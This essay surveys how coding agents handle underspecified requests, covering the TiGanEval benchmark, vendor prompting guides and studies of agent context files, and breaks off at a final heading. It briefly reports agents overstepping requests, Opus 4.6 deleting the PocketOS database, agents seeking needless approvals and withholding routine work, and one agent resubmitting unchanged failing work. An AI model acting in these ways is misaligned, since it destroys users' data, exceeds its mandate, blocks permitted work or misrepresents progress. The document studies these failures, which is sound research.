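Let *r*₁ be "unpaid orders get another attempt" and *r*₂ be "no order is charged twice". The plain retry module meets only *r*₁, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. Leaving the checkout unchanged meets only *r*₂ and scores 0 × 1 = 0, so excessive caution also fails.

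Let *S*ₖ be the stated requirements in round *k*, and *I*ₜ the agent's inferred requirements at step *t*. A new round starts when the user has seen the delivered work and sent another instruction. An agent executes literally if *I*ₜ = *S*ₖ at every step of the round. Such an agent can learn that double charging is a problem only after it delivers a module that double charges and the user complains.

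Liu and colleagues call the alternative "outcome alignment": delivering work with *U* = 1 while the stated requirements are still incomplete. They say an agent can do this only by working out the missing requirements from the project, but it could also do so by luck. Leach mentions that one of Stripe's code libraries automatically retries with an idempotency key. An agent that happened to use that library could charge every order once without reading any logs.

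### When the user doesn't know either

*Ambig-SWE* and *HiL-Bench* gave a simulated person the missing details, so the agent only had to ask. But the shop's owner can't say what happened to the timed-out payments, because the owner hasn't checked. Under the rule for when to ask, a question the user can't answer has no value, because it doesn't improve the agent's chance of success.

The owner knows that customers shouldn't pay twice, and would say so if asked, but doesn't know that retrying would charge some of them twice. The agent therefore has to find this out before it can ask a useful question, such as "Most of these payments went through. Should I retry only the ones that didn't?"

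### How TiGanEval works

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, TiGanEval, around gaps of this kind. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as running a machine-learning experiment. Each task has five true requirements, fixed before the agent starts. The agent can find evidence for all of them in the project's code or records, or by running experiments. The first instruction covers none of the requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. It may also contain a mistaken idea, such as splitting a list at every comma when some items contain commas.

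AI agents made the tasks by taking fully specified ones and removing what a plausible owner wouldn't know. Human experts then tested and repaired every task.

GPT-5.6-Terra plays the owner. When the agent delivers work that fails, the owner sees one consequence, such as an order charged twice, and writes a new message about it. The owner never sees the list of requirements, and replies "I do not know" to questions beyond their knowledge.

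There are three conditions:

- **Literal:** The agent gets the incomplete instruction and a prompt telling it to treat the owner's requests as the complete specification.
- **Partial:** The agent gets the same incomplete instruction and a prompt telling it that the owner's messages are evidence and may be wrong about causes.
- **Full:** The agent gets the second prompt and an instruction that states all five requirements.

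Agents could submit up to four times in the first two conditions and once in the third.

### What the models scored

These are the results for GPT-5.6-Sol:

| Condition | Submission | Requirements met | Tasks with all five met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | First | 31.9% | 3.1% |
| Literal | Fourth | 48.8% | 14.1% |
| Partial | First | 48.8% | 10.9% |
| Partial | Fourth | 61.9% | 29.7% |
| Full | First | 88.8% | 64.1% |

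Liu and colleagues tested twelve models, eight of which they class as frontier models. On the first submission, those eight had task completion rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. The best of them, MiMo-v2.6-Pro, fell from 81.3% to 28.1%. Even so, treating the instruction as evidence raised the share of requirements met on the first submission by 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points compared with executing it literally.

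With the partial instruction, GPT-5.6-Sol's first submission met every requirement on 17.5% of the software tasks and on none of the research tasks. Missing a software requirement usually breaks something the agent can run, but missing a research requirement, such as a control that an experiment needs, causes no error message, so the agent has to find the omission by reading.

These results don't show how literally the models interpret requests by default, because one prompt required a literal reading and the other encouraged the opposite. The first prompt even banned agents from using the project's documentation or failed experiments to infer further requirements.

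The literal agents also met more requirements than their instructions covered. The first instruction covers about 14% of the requirements on average, but the frontier models met 26% to 50% on their first literal submission. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met all five in 12 of the 64 tasks, although no instruction covered more than two. Either ordinary programming habits satisfied the other requirements or the agent inferred some of them despite the ban. In both cases, the comparison probably understates the difference between truly literal execution and using the evidence.

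### One task in detail

One owner, Marek, wants a nightly check that a company's services still have their approved settings. The old script once reported that every service had changed when the machines had only listed their settings in a different order, and the duty operator stopped opening its reports. Marek asks for a check that doesn't report reordered settings as changes.

That covers one requirement. Recorded runs and other project files reveal the other four, such as keeping one entry for a problem that lasts several nights. The table gives the number of requirements met after each submission.

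| Model and condition | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna, full | 5 | | | |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, partial | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, literal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi-K3, partial | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, partial | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

After Luna's first partial submission, Marek complained about duplicate entries. Luna adopted the project's own rules for identifying an entry, which also met a requirement Marek had never mentioned, about closing and reopening entries. Sol got a similar complaint and removed the symptom, but another symptom of the same mistake appeared in the next review. Sol then resubmitted its work twice without changing it.

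The literal version of Luna failed even the requirement that Marek had stated. The full rule was to convert all settings to a standard form before storing them, but Luna stored them raw. Marek didn't mention storage, so the score of zero is partly because he stated only part of the requirement.

### Why the partial attempts failed

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts from the partial condition and assigned each a main cause. The payment examples in the last column are invented.

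| Cause | Attempts | What it might look like in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a documented rule with one of its own | 25 | Assumes every payment older than a minute has failed |
| Ran a test that exposed the problem but never fixed it | 21 | Sees two charges for one order and submits anyway |
| Fixed the reported case but not the rule | 11 | Prevents double charges only for the kind of order in the complaint |
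| Followed the owner's mistaken belief against the records | 10 | Pays again although the logs show a charge |
| Never ran the decisive test | 5 | Doesn't compare a timed-out order with the payment records |
| Broke something that worked | 4 | Stops retrying unpaid orders |
| Got stuck in a loop, ran out of room or otherwise broke down | 24 | |

Only the ten attempts that followed the owner's mistaken belief were clearly literal readings in the usual sense. Inventing a rule was more than twice as common. This is partly expected, because the prompt told these agents not to treat the owner's words as a specification. But it means that telling a model to read less literally won't fix most of these failures. In 21 attempts, the agent had the evidence on its screen.

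Complaints from the owner helped some models much more than others. Over four submissions, Kimi-K3 went from completing 21.9% of the tasks to 59.4%, which closed about 70% of the gap to its score with full instructions. GPT-5.6-Sol closed about 35% of its gap. After the first submission, the frontier models fixed 37.0% to 58.7% of the reported problems by the next submission, but met at most 17.6% of the missed requirements that nobody had reported.

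One reason is that a complaint describes an incident rather than the rule the software should follow. In another task, the owner reported that a connection stayed open after a response ended. The actual requirement was to close the connection exactly once, whether the response finished or failed, or the program abandoned it halfway. A user who has found a double charge should therefore write "Never charge any order twice" as well as "You charged order 1042 twice."

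Making the agent plan first didn't help either. Liu and colleagues had three models investigate the project without editing it, write a plan and then carry it out. The share of requirements met fell from 68.8% to 55.3% for Kimi-K3 and from 66.3% to 55.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Luna's share rose from 41.6% to 45.9%, but it didn't complete more tasks than before. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then followed an incomplete plan. The experiment tested only one way of planning, and a planning phase that required agents to check the records might do better.

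### Whether a person would have noticed

No people attempted the TiGanEval tasks, so the results can't show that a human programmer would have found the missing requirements. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) gives some reason to doubt it. Some participants in that study were asked to write code to store users' passwords but weren't told to do it securely, and they didn't. Of ten who were told, seven at least hashed the passwords, which means storing a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. One participant who left out security said they thought "the purpose of the study is not about security".

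The participants knew they were in a study and might have been more careful in a real job. But a later paper, *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), describes a field study in which freelance developers also ignored security unless someone prompted them. Like the request for payment retries, the instruction was easy to carry out but left out the requirement that mattered most to the people affected.

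### How often real instructions leave something out

Liu and colleagues found that the first instruction was incomplete in 56% of real coding sessions, but this figure is rough. With 100 sessions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 66%. The annotators also knew what each user said later, and may have counted some changes of mind as requirements missing from the first instruction.

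The abstract describes 52% of the useful later requirements as inferable from the project, but the annotators could count as evidence anything that had happened in the session before the user stated the requirement, including errors and the results of the agent's own work. An agent that read the project before starting work would probably have inferred fewer.

The sessions came from the *SWE-chat* collection (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026). The developers in it work on public projects and chose to have their sessions logged, so they are early adopters and may not write instructions the way other people do. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted or objected after about half of their prompts.

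Users may not have written some of the messages recorded as theirs. *RealSWE* (2026) used the same collection and kept only 718 first requests from 5,851 sessions, partly for this reason. Liu and colleagues don't describe a similar check.

### Whether the agent may add what nobody requested

An agent that adds requirements may be exceeding its mandate. Someone who asks for a retry module doesn't want a rewritten checkout. Similarly, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which covers the law on people who act for others, includes a duty to stay within one's authority and follow lawful instructions.

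But that authority is wider than the literal instruction. Open Casebook's *Agency* quotes another rule from the same restatement, which extends authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. A driver who has to deliver a package across the country may buy petrol on the sender's behalf but not a games console. These rules are for people, but the distinction is also useful for software. Checking for an earlier charge is like buying petrol, because it is part of doing the job properly. Refunding customers whom the old checkout had charged twice might be a good idea, but that is a separate decision about the shop's money, so the agent should report those customers and let the owner decide.

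A more serious problem is that the agent may be wrong about what the owner wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) mathematically compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers a person's preferences from their orders and then does what seems best. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot has the right model of what they might care about, inference does at least as well as obedience on average. But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, obedience can do better. For example, an agent might remove a slow step from the checkout without knowing that the accountants depend on it. The paper concludes that robots should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are imperfect.

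TiGanEval largely avoids this danger because its reviewers made sure that the evidence pointed to one correct behaviour for each requirement. Real projects don't guarantee this. TiGanEval's score also has no separate penalty for unrequested changes, whereas UnderSpecBench counts them as excess scope. An agent could therefore do well on TiGanEval with habits that would be dangerous elsewhere.

Developers complain about unrequested additions, but they complain more often about misread requests and broken constraints. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. The agent had gone beyond the request in 10.2% of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27.0% and broken an explicit constraint in 38.3%,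 with some episodes counted more than once. In some of the episodes where it went beyond the request, the agent had taken a question about the code as permission to change it. These figures include only what developers noticed and objected to, so they don't show how many additions were welcome.

The objection is strongest when an inferred requirement conflicts with an explicit one. If the owner had written "pay again without checking anything", the agent would need to report what the logs show and ask before building the module. The actual request didn't rule out a check, so the agent can include one and tell the owner, "Most timed-out payments had gone through, so the module looks for a charge before it sends another." Even if the owner doesn't know why the checkout times out, they can help by describing the result they want and setting a limit. For example, they could write, "Find out why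 payments time out, make sure each order is charged once, and change only the payment code."

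## The same prompt on successive models

A line such as "change only the payment code" can stay in a company's prompt for years while the company's model changes every few months, and a new model may respond differently to the same words. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the current Claude models, says that if a programmer asks, "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?", Claude will sometimes list suggestions when the programmer wanted it to edit the code.

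Either response is defensible. Read literally, the prompt is a request for suggestions, and many colleagues would give only those. But people also use "can you" to give polite orders, and someone talking to an agent that can edit files may expect it to edit them. A programmer who gets an unwanted list has to send one more message, whereas an unwanted edit may take longer to find and undo. A model's response depends partly on its training, which changes between releases.

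### Requirements that nobody stated

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They chose three tasks that a company might build a product around: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. Some came from published prompts, and GPT-4o suggested others by looking for ways an answer could fail. They kept a requirement if at least one of three people thought it important, so the list probably includes some that many users wouldn't miss.

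Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements. The selection shifted by one between prompts, for example from requirements 1 to 10 to requirements 2 to 11. Every requirement appeared in half of the prompts, so the researchers could compare results with and without it. Short programs or a language model checked the answers, and the model's judgments matched people's 95.6% of the time.

This test used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. On average, they met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt omitted it. In 41.1% of cases, though, a model met the omitted requirement in at least 98% of its answers. This standard is strict, since a model that warned about bad weather in 90% of its answers would have failed it.

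| Kind of requirement | Cases in which the model nearly always met it unprompted |
|---|---|
| About format | 70.7% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |
| All requirements | 41.1% |
| Applies only in some situations | 22.9% |

The second row suggests that models would do much of what prompt writers ask for without being told, such as starting with a summary. The weather warning is a better use of a sentence, but it is easy to forget because most of a developer's test conversations won't involve bad weather.

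### What an update can break

Yang and colleagues then compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. When a newer version replaced an older one, most results held steady or improved, but 22.9% got worse. If the prompt omitted a requirement, 5.9% of results fell by more than 20 points, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. For example, if the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce it.

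About 94% of the results for omitted requirements had no such drop, so "almost twice" makes the problem sound worse than it is. But at a 5.9% rate, a product that relies on 20 unstated requirements would lose about one per update (20 × 0.059 ≈ 1.2). The developer might not notice, because the prompt hasn't changed and nobody recorded that the old model was meeting the requirement by default.

These models are old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones, but the researchers' explanation would still apply. Training new versions to follow instructions better helps them keep meeting the requirements stated in the prompt, but it can also change what they do when the prompt doesn't specify something.

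### Stating everything at once

Writing every requirement into the prompt does not ensure that a model will meet them all. When a prompt stated only one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average and Llama 79.7%, so they missed about three or four in a typical answer.

Some requirements conflicted with each other, but compliance with others fell for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's accuracy at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points in prompts with many requirements.

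A model that follows a stated requirement 85% of the time may still do worse when the prompt omits it, so this doesn't show that a requirement is better left out. Yang and colleagues also tested the more useful comparison, between the full list and a well-chosen part of it.

They gave each requirement a value, *r*ᵢ, of 1 if the prompt stated it and 0 if not. A selection is then a row of ones and zeros, *r* = (*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ), and its score, *f*(*r*), is the average accuracy on all the requirements, including the omitted ones. The aim is to find

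*r*\* = arg max *f*(*r*)

which is the selection with the highest score. Twenty requirements allow 2²⁰ selections, or about a million, so a program tried a few and used their scores to decide what to try next. A second program rewrote the prompt with feedback on each requirement. Both started from prompts that stated 19 requirements, with Llama 3.3 70B as the reader:

| | Explaining code | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
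|---|---|---|---|
| 19 requirements stated | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| Program chooses which to state | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |
| Program rewrites the prompt | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |

Choosing what to state helped a lot with product descriptions and very little with the other two tasks, but it cut the prompts to roughly half their length without making any results worse. The researchers also tried OpenAI's prompt improver, which more than doubled the length and gave inconsistent results.

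A prompt writer can do something similar by hand, removing a requirement, running the prompt on a few dozen examples, and putting the requirement back if the model misses it. A requirement removed from the prompt should still be tested, because the next model may not meet it by default.

### How developers describe their models

The companies that sell the models publish guides to prompting them. The model descriptions below are the companies' own and seldom include figures, but they are a useful record of the model habits that developers thought customers would need to correct.

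In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned customers that their new models followed instructions more literally than earlier ones. OpenAI wrote in its guide to GPT-4.1 that earlier models had inferred more of what the user wanted. Anthropic told customers who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier Claude models that they might have to request it from Claude 4. In its guide, it suggested adding "Include as many relevant features and interactions as possible" to the prompt "Create an analytics dashboard."

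Some later Claude models had the opposite problem. A November 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tended to create extra files and build in flexibility that nobody had requested. Opus 4.6 was the model that deleted the PocketOS database, and Anthropic warns in the same document that, without guidance, it might delete files or take other actions that are hard to reverse.

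Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* again warns that the model reads prompts literally and "does not infer requests you didn't make". If a user asks for a format in one section of a document, the model won't apply it to the others unless asked. Anthropic adds that this is most noticeable at low effort, where effort is the setting for how much the model thinks and does. The same model can therefore read the same prompt more or less literally depending on a setting the user may never see.

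Anthropic gives the example of a code-review prompt that tells the model to report only serious problems. Suppose a program has ten bugs, three of them serious. An older model finds six and reports five, including some minor ones. A newer model finds eight and reports only the three serious ones. The newer model has found more bugs and followed the instruction, but the share of bugs reported has fallen from 50% to 30%, so a company using the prompt may conclude that the newer model is worse at finding bugs. If the company wanted every bug reported, it had been relying on the older model's failure to follow the instruction.

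OpenAI's *Model guidance* similarly says that GPT-5.5 reads prompts in a "literal and thorough manner". But the guide also offers a sample instruction to make reasonable assumptions and keep going when a request is clear enough to attempt. A developer can therefore get a model that follows wording closely to fill gaps by instructing it to do so.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends a brief instruction where earlier models needed every unwanted behaviour listed. It also reports that the model occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email or making backup branches, and that late in a long session it may ask permission when it already has enough to proceed. By contrast, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that existing Fable 5 prompts should work well without changes.

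The newest guides deal more with unnecessary questions and pauses. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask "where earlier models would make assumptions", so it may stop when the user expected it to continue. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says that GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes proposes a next step and waits for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* covers agents that ask for approvals they don't need, hold back routine work, or end a turn with an offer to continue.

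If these accounts are right, models haven't moved steadily from following literal wording to inferring intentions. One release does too little, a later one does too much, and the next asks too often. A model that asks whether the programmer wants edits has gone beyond literal reading, because it has identified both readings of the request. Its only error is misjudging whether the question is worth the interruption.

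### Opposite corrections for the same question

Because the models tend to behave differently, the guides recommend different additions to the standing instructions. The last column below is a prediction based on the wording, since no company published a test of it.

| Suggested instruction | Guide | Likely response to "Can you suggest some changes?" |
|---|---|---|
| "By default, implement changes rather than only suggesting them" | General Claude guide | Edits the function |
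| Don't change files unless clearly told to | General Claude guide | Lists suggestions |
| If the user asks a question, report the findings and stop | Claude Fable 5 | Lists suggestions |
| Treat "can you…" as an instruction to do the work | GPT-6 Astra | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the programmer asked for suggestions, so a model could follow the instruction perfectly by producing only a list.

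An instruction like the first one can cause trouble when a newer model replaces the one it was written for. A company might add it because its current model keeps suggesting changes instead of making them. If the next model already tends to act, it may edit the code every time someone asks a question about it. Anthropic describes a similar problem with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Customers had written lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" for models that used their tools too little, and the newer models then used them too much. Anthropic advised saying the same thing in an ordinary tone.

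Some of the sample instructions are also worth checking before copying. One for GPT-6 Astra forbids "unsolicited warnings" about hypothetical risks. In the shop with the payment timeouts, the agent's most useful message was an unsolicited warning that most of the payments had gone through. That risk wasn't hypothetical, because there was evidence for it in the logs, but a model could easily apply the ban too broadly.

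### What the developers say they want

Both companies also publish general rules for how their models should behave. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic released in January 2026 and uses in training, says Claude should aim to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording.

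Both aims are reasonable, but neither settles whether a model should suggest changes to the programmer's function or make them. Either response could be defended as the right balance. The rules also don't guarantee a particular result. Opus 4.8 came out after the constitution, and Anthropic still describes it as interpreting instructions literally.

The company presents this as partly an advantage. Customers who run a carefully tested prompt thousands of times a day want predictable behaviour, and a model that infers unstated wishes may infer different ones each time. Someone typing a quick request into a chat benefits more from a model that fills in missing details. The same model serves both, so no single degree of literalness will suit all its users.

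### Describing the result instead of the steps

Older prompts often laid out a procedure, because earlier models tended to lose track without one. OpenAI now advises against this for GPT-5.5 unless the exact steps matter. It recommends describing the outcome, what counts as success, the limits and when to stop. OpenAI says too many steps can narrow the model's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical.

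Anthropic's guides support the same conclusion. In *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) tells users to hand over the whole task, describe what "done" looks like and say when the model should stop and ask. The Fable 5 guide adds that the model does better when users give the reason for a request.

For the function, a prompt in the older style might be:

> Open the file. Read the function. List its problems. Fix them one at a time. Run the tests after each fix. Explain every change.

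A prompt in the newer style might be:

> Customers are abandoning large orders because this function takes four seconds. Get it under one second without changing what it returns. Edit it directly, but ask me before you touch any other file.

The second prompt is about as short as the first, and it resolves the ambiguity with "edit it directly". It also gives the agent a way to tell whether it has finished. With the first prompt, the agent could follow every step, tidy up the variable names and leave the function as slow as before.

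Giving the reason for an instruction helps with cases the writer didn't foresee. Anthropic gives the example of a rule never to use ellipses, and improves it by explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. A model given this reason could also avoid tables and web addresses, which the rule doesn't mention. In the function example, a model told about the abandoned orders could infer that speed matters most for large orders.

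The independent evidence for this advice is strongest for stating the limits. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch. The advice to drop the steps has less support, and Jo's four-part procedure for the car wash question shows that fixed steps can help when they make a model consider something it would otherwise skip.

Steps are also still necessary when the order matters, and Anthropic's general guide still recommends numbered steps in that case. The learners who switched off their word processors before removing the diskettes needed to be told the order, because a description of the result wouldn't have protected the diskettes.

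### Deciding what the model should ask about

Writers are most likely to neglect the part of this advice about naming the decisions they want to keep for themselves. OpenAI's suggested wording for GPT-6.2 Astra has the model stop only if the scope changes significantly, if it is blocked, if the user has to make a decision, or before an irreversible or destructive action. Otherwise, the model should make reasonable, reversible assumptions and report them. This is close to the rule of deciding whether to ask by how much harm a wrong guess could do, since an irreversible mistake may do far more harm than a reversible one.

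OpenAI also recommends having GPT-6 Astra do all the preparation it is authorised to do before asking for approval. The programmer can then judge a finished edit, which is easier than judging a plan. This works well for an edit that the programmer can throw away, but less well when the preparation would take hours and one early question could show that it was the wrong job.

Writers can't list decisions they haven't thought of. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works at the company, says some requirements are so obvious to him that he would never write them down, though he would recognise them if he saw them. He has Claude interview him before it starts, asking one question at a time and prioritising those whose answers would change the design. He also has it build quick mock-ups, because objecting to something on the screen is often easier than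 describing what you want.

Shihipar warns against too much detail as well as too little. If the instructions are very specific, Claude may follow them when it should change course. If they are vague, it falls back on common industry practice, which may not fit the project. This is one user's experience with his employer's product, but his point about vague instructions resembles what Liu and colleagues found in TiGanEval, where agents often replaced a project's documented rule with one of their own.

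### Showing the prompt to a colleague

Anthropic's general guide suggests testing a prompt by showing it to a colleague who knows little about the task and asking them to follow it, because "If they'd be confused, Claude will be too." This test assumes that the same instructions confuse people and models.

In Pickering and colleagues' study, people and models both struggled when a familiar task had an unusual twist. A colleague will probably notice if a prompt refers to a document it doesn't include, or leaves out what the output is for.

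But a colleague can think a prompt is clear even when a model will get it wrong. Few people would call the car wash question confusing, yet most of the models in Opper's test got it wrong. A colleague fills in the missing fact without noticing that it is missing, and so is unlikely to report the gaps that mislead some models.

The test can also fail because a reader can interpret an instruction differently from how you meant it without being confused. Two programmers could both find "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" clear, and one would write a list while the other edited the code. The students who took an ambiguous passage for a wrestling match weren't confused either. It is better to have the colleague do the task, or describe exactly what they would do, and compare that with what you wanted. Carroll and his colleagues found the problem with the diskette warning by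 watching people follow the manual, not by asking whether it was clear.

A colleague may also be confused by something a model would understand, such as a technical abbreviation. And a new model release won't change how a colleague reads a prompt. Someone who approved the code-review prompt for the older Claude would approve it again for Opus 4.8, and wouldn't predict that the new model would report fewer bugs. The colleague test is worth doing once, when writing the prompt, but it can't replace running the prompt on the new model.

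### What outsiders have measured

Independent evidence on the newest models is mostly indirect. Some of it comes from outsiders who have extracted and compared the system prompts Anthropic writes for its own products. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the system prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The older prompt told Claude to avoid excessive formatting and to write reports without bullet points unless asked. The newer one allows lists when the content is complex enough for them to help. This change fits Anthropic's advice to customers that, because Fable 5.1 already formats less than earlier models, an old instruction against formatting may now remove structure the reader needs.

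The Product Compass newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports a larger change in the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 was about 70% shorter than the full version. The Opus prompt went from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on. Smaller models didn't get the same cut. Anthropic apparently concluded that its strongest models needed fewer instructions, and it tells its customers the same.

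These comparisons show that a developer changed its prompts, but not that the models became better or worse at understanding people. To measure that, someone would have to give the same incomplete requests to successive versions of a model in the same harness, and count both missed intentions and unrequested actions. Yang and colleagues came closest, using models from 2024, but they counted only missed requirements.

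GPT-5.1 seldom asked questions in the block-building game, and GPT-5.4 seldom did in *HiL-Bench*. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more willing to ask, which would be a change, but neither study included that model. The results of *AM-Bench* suggest that the harness could also hide such a change.

A developer who is about to switch models can run a small version of the missing experiment. The developer sends "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" to the old and new models 20 times each, with the usual standing instructions, and counts how many runs change the file. A program can do the counting without parsing the answers. If the old model edited the file twice and the new one edits it 14 times, the prompt needs another instruction, such as "List your suggestions and don't edit the file", before anyone else uses it.

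The same check can reveal instructions that have become unnecessary. Osmani recommends deleting "think carefully" from prompts for Opus 5.5, because the model already thinks before every reply. Anthropic found that telling Claude to check its own work reliably catches errors on most models, but makes Opus 5 check too much, which takes longer and costs more. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises starting with the shortest prompt that still does the job instead of carrying over every old instruction. This is safest for a team that has kept a list of what the old instructions were for.

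## Instruction files and documentation written for coding agents

A software team usually keeps its standing instructions to a coding agent in a context file. Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file. The harness gives the file to the model at the start of every session. The agent has to search the project or fetch a web page for anything else.

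The model receives the context file as an order. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md directly after the system prompt, with a note that the model "MUST follow" its instructions "exactly as written". Code and web pages arrive later, as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text on a web page can't redirect the agent.

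An agent may also receive an incomplete version of a web page, because some harnesses cut long pages short or have another model summarise them first. *Can agents read your documentation?* mentions a page of only 97 lines that agents couldn't see because of its styling code. A search may return one section of a manual without the warning in the section before it.

A person reading documentation sees the headings and warning boxes, skims, turns back, and can usually tell when half a page is missing. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) points out that a person who can't find a folder mentioned in a manual will also notice the problem and ask a colleague, whereas an agent may act on the instruction file without asking. The agent also starts each session with no memory of the last one, so it can't learn that a particular line is wrong.

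### What developers put in context files

*Agent READMEs* (2025), a survey of 2,303 context files, found that the files were long, hard to read, and made up mostly of practical instructions. Developers kept adding small pieces and rarely deleted anything. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025), which covers only Claude Code's files, found that the most common content was how to build and run the project.

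In their review of these surveys, Ghimire and Damian report that security and performance seldom came up. They also cite a census in which 74% of the directives to agents gave no reason. The missing reasons matter if Anthropic is right that a reason helps a model handle cases the writer didn't foresee.

### Whether the files help

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested context files on 300 established benchmark tasks and 138 new ones. The new tasks came from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. Four models attempted the tasks without a context file and with one that a coding agent had generated. On the new tasks, they were also tested with the developers' own files. Automatic tests checked the code.

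Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the established tasks and 2% on the new ones, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. All three changes could have been due to chance, but the developers' files did reliably better than the generated ones. The paper's introduction gives the difference as 7%, although the 2.4% rise and the 2% drop add up to about 4.4%.

Both kinds of file made the work more expensive. These are the average costs per task on the new tasks:

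| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

The agents acted on the instruction files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for some of the cost. But overviews of the project's folders, which most of the generated instruction files contained, didn't help them find the right file any sooner.

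This experiment probably understates what a context file can do. A context file can help most when a request is vague, but many of the original requests were too vague to test, so the researchers had a model rewrite them as detailed descriptions. The tests also checked only whether the code worked, so an agent got no credit for following the team's naming conventions.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, got a more favourable result by measuring speed. They had Codex redo 124 small changes from 10 projects with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median run time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and the median amount of text the model wrote fell by 16.6%. However, the median total of text read and written barely changed, and the researchers didn't test whether the code was correct.

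Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and Codex with and without a context file on tasks from three projects. With the file, Claude Code's success rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6% of runs, while Codex's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Khatri calculated that it would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time.

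A one-line warning in one of Khatri's files that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes does seem to have helped. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per run, compared with 3.67 without it, and the average run took 34 minutes instead of 45. This comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving. But the effect is plausible, because without the warning an agent can learn that the tests are slow only by running them.

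### Files written by people and by models

Gloaguen and colleagues advise against generated context files for now. Other results suggest that the problem is how the model writes the file. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) had a model invent bugs for a project, try to fix them using the current guidance, judge its own attempts and revise the guidance. After three to five rounds, a small Qwen model solved 33.0% of a separate set of real tasks, compared with 28.3% using the unrevised guidance and 25.5% using none.

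The revised guidance mostly helped the agent submit fixes that the tests could evaluate. About 59% of those fixes were correct with either version of the guidance. The revision also made the guidance 63% longer, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of better content from that of added length. Guidance tuned for the Qwen model disrupted a different model's work, so a file that helps one agent may hinder another.

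Studies of skill files, which hold instructions for one kind of task, show a similar pattern. In *SkillsBench* (2026), files people had curated raised success by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while files the agent wrote for itself beforehand lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points. But in *Skill∞* (2026), files that a program had repeatedly optimised beat the human ones, with 60.7% success against 56.4%. A model can apparently write good instructions if they are tested and it is told where they failed. Carroll's team improved their manual in much the same way, by watching learners use the drafts.

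### When the file is out of date

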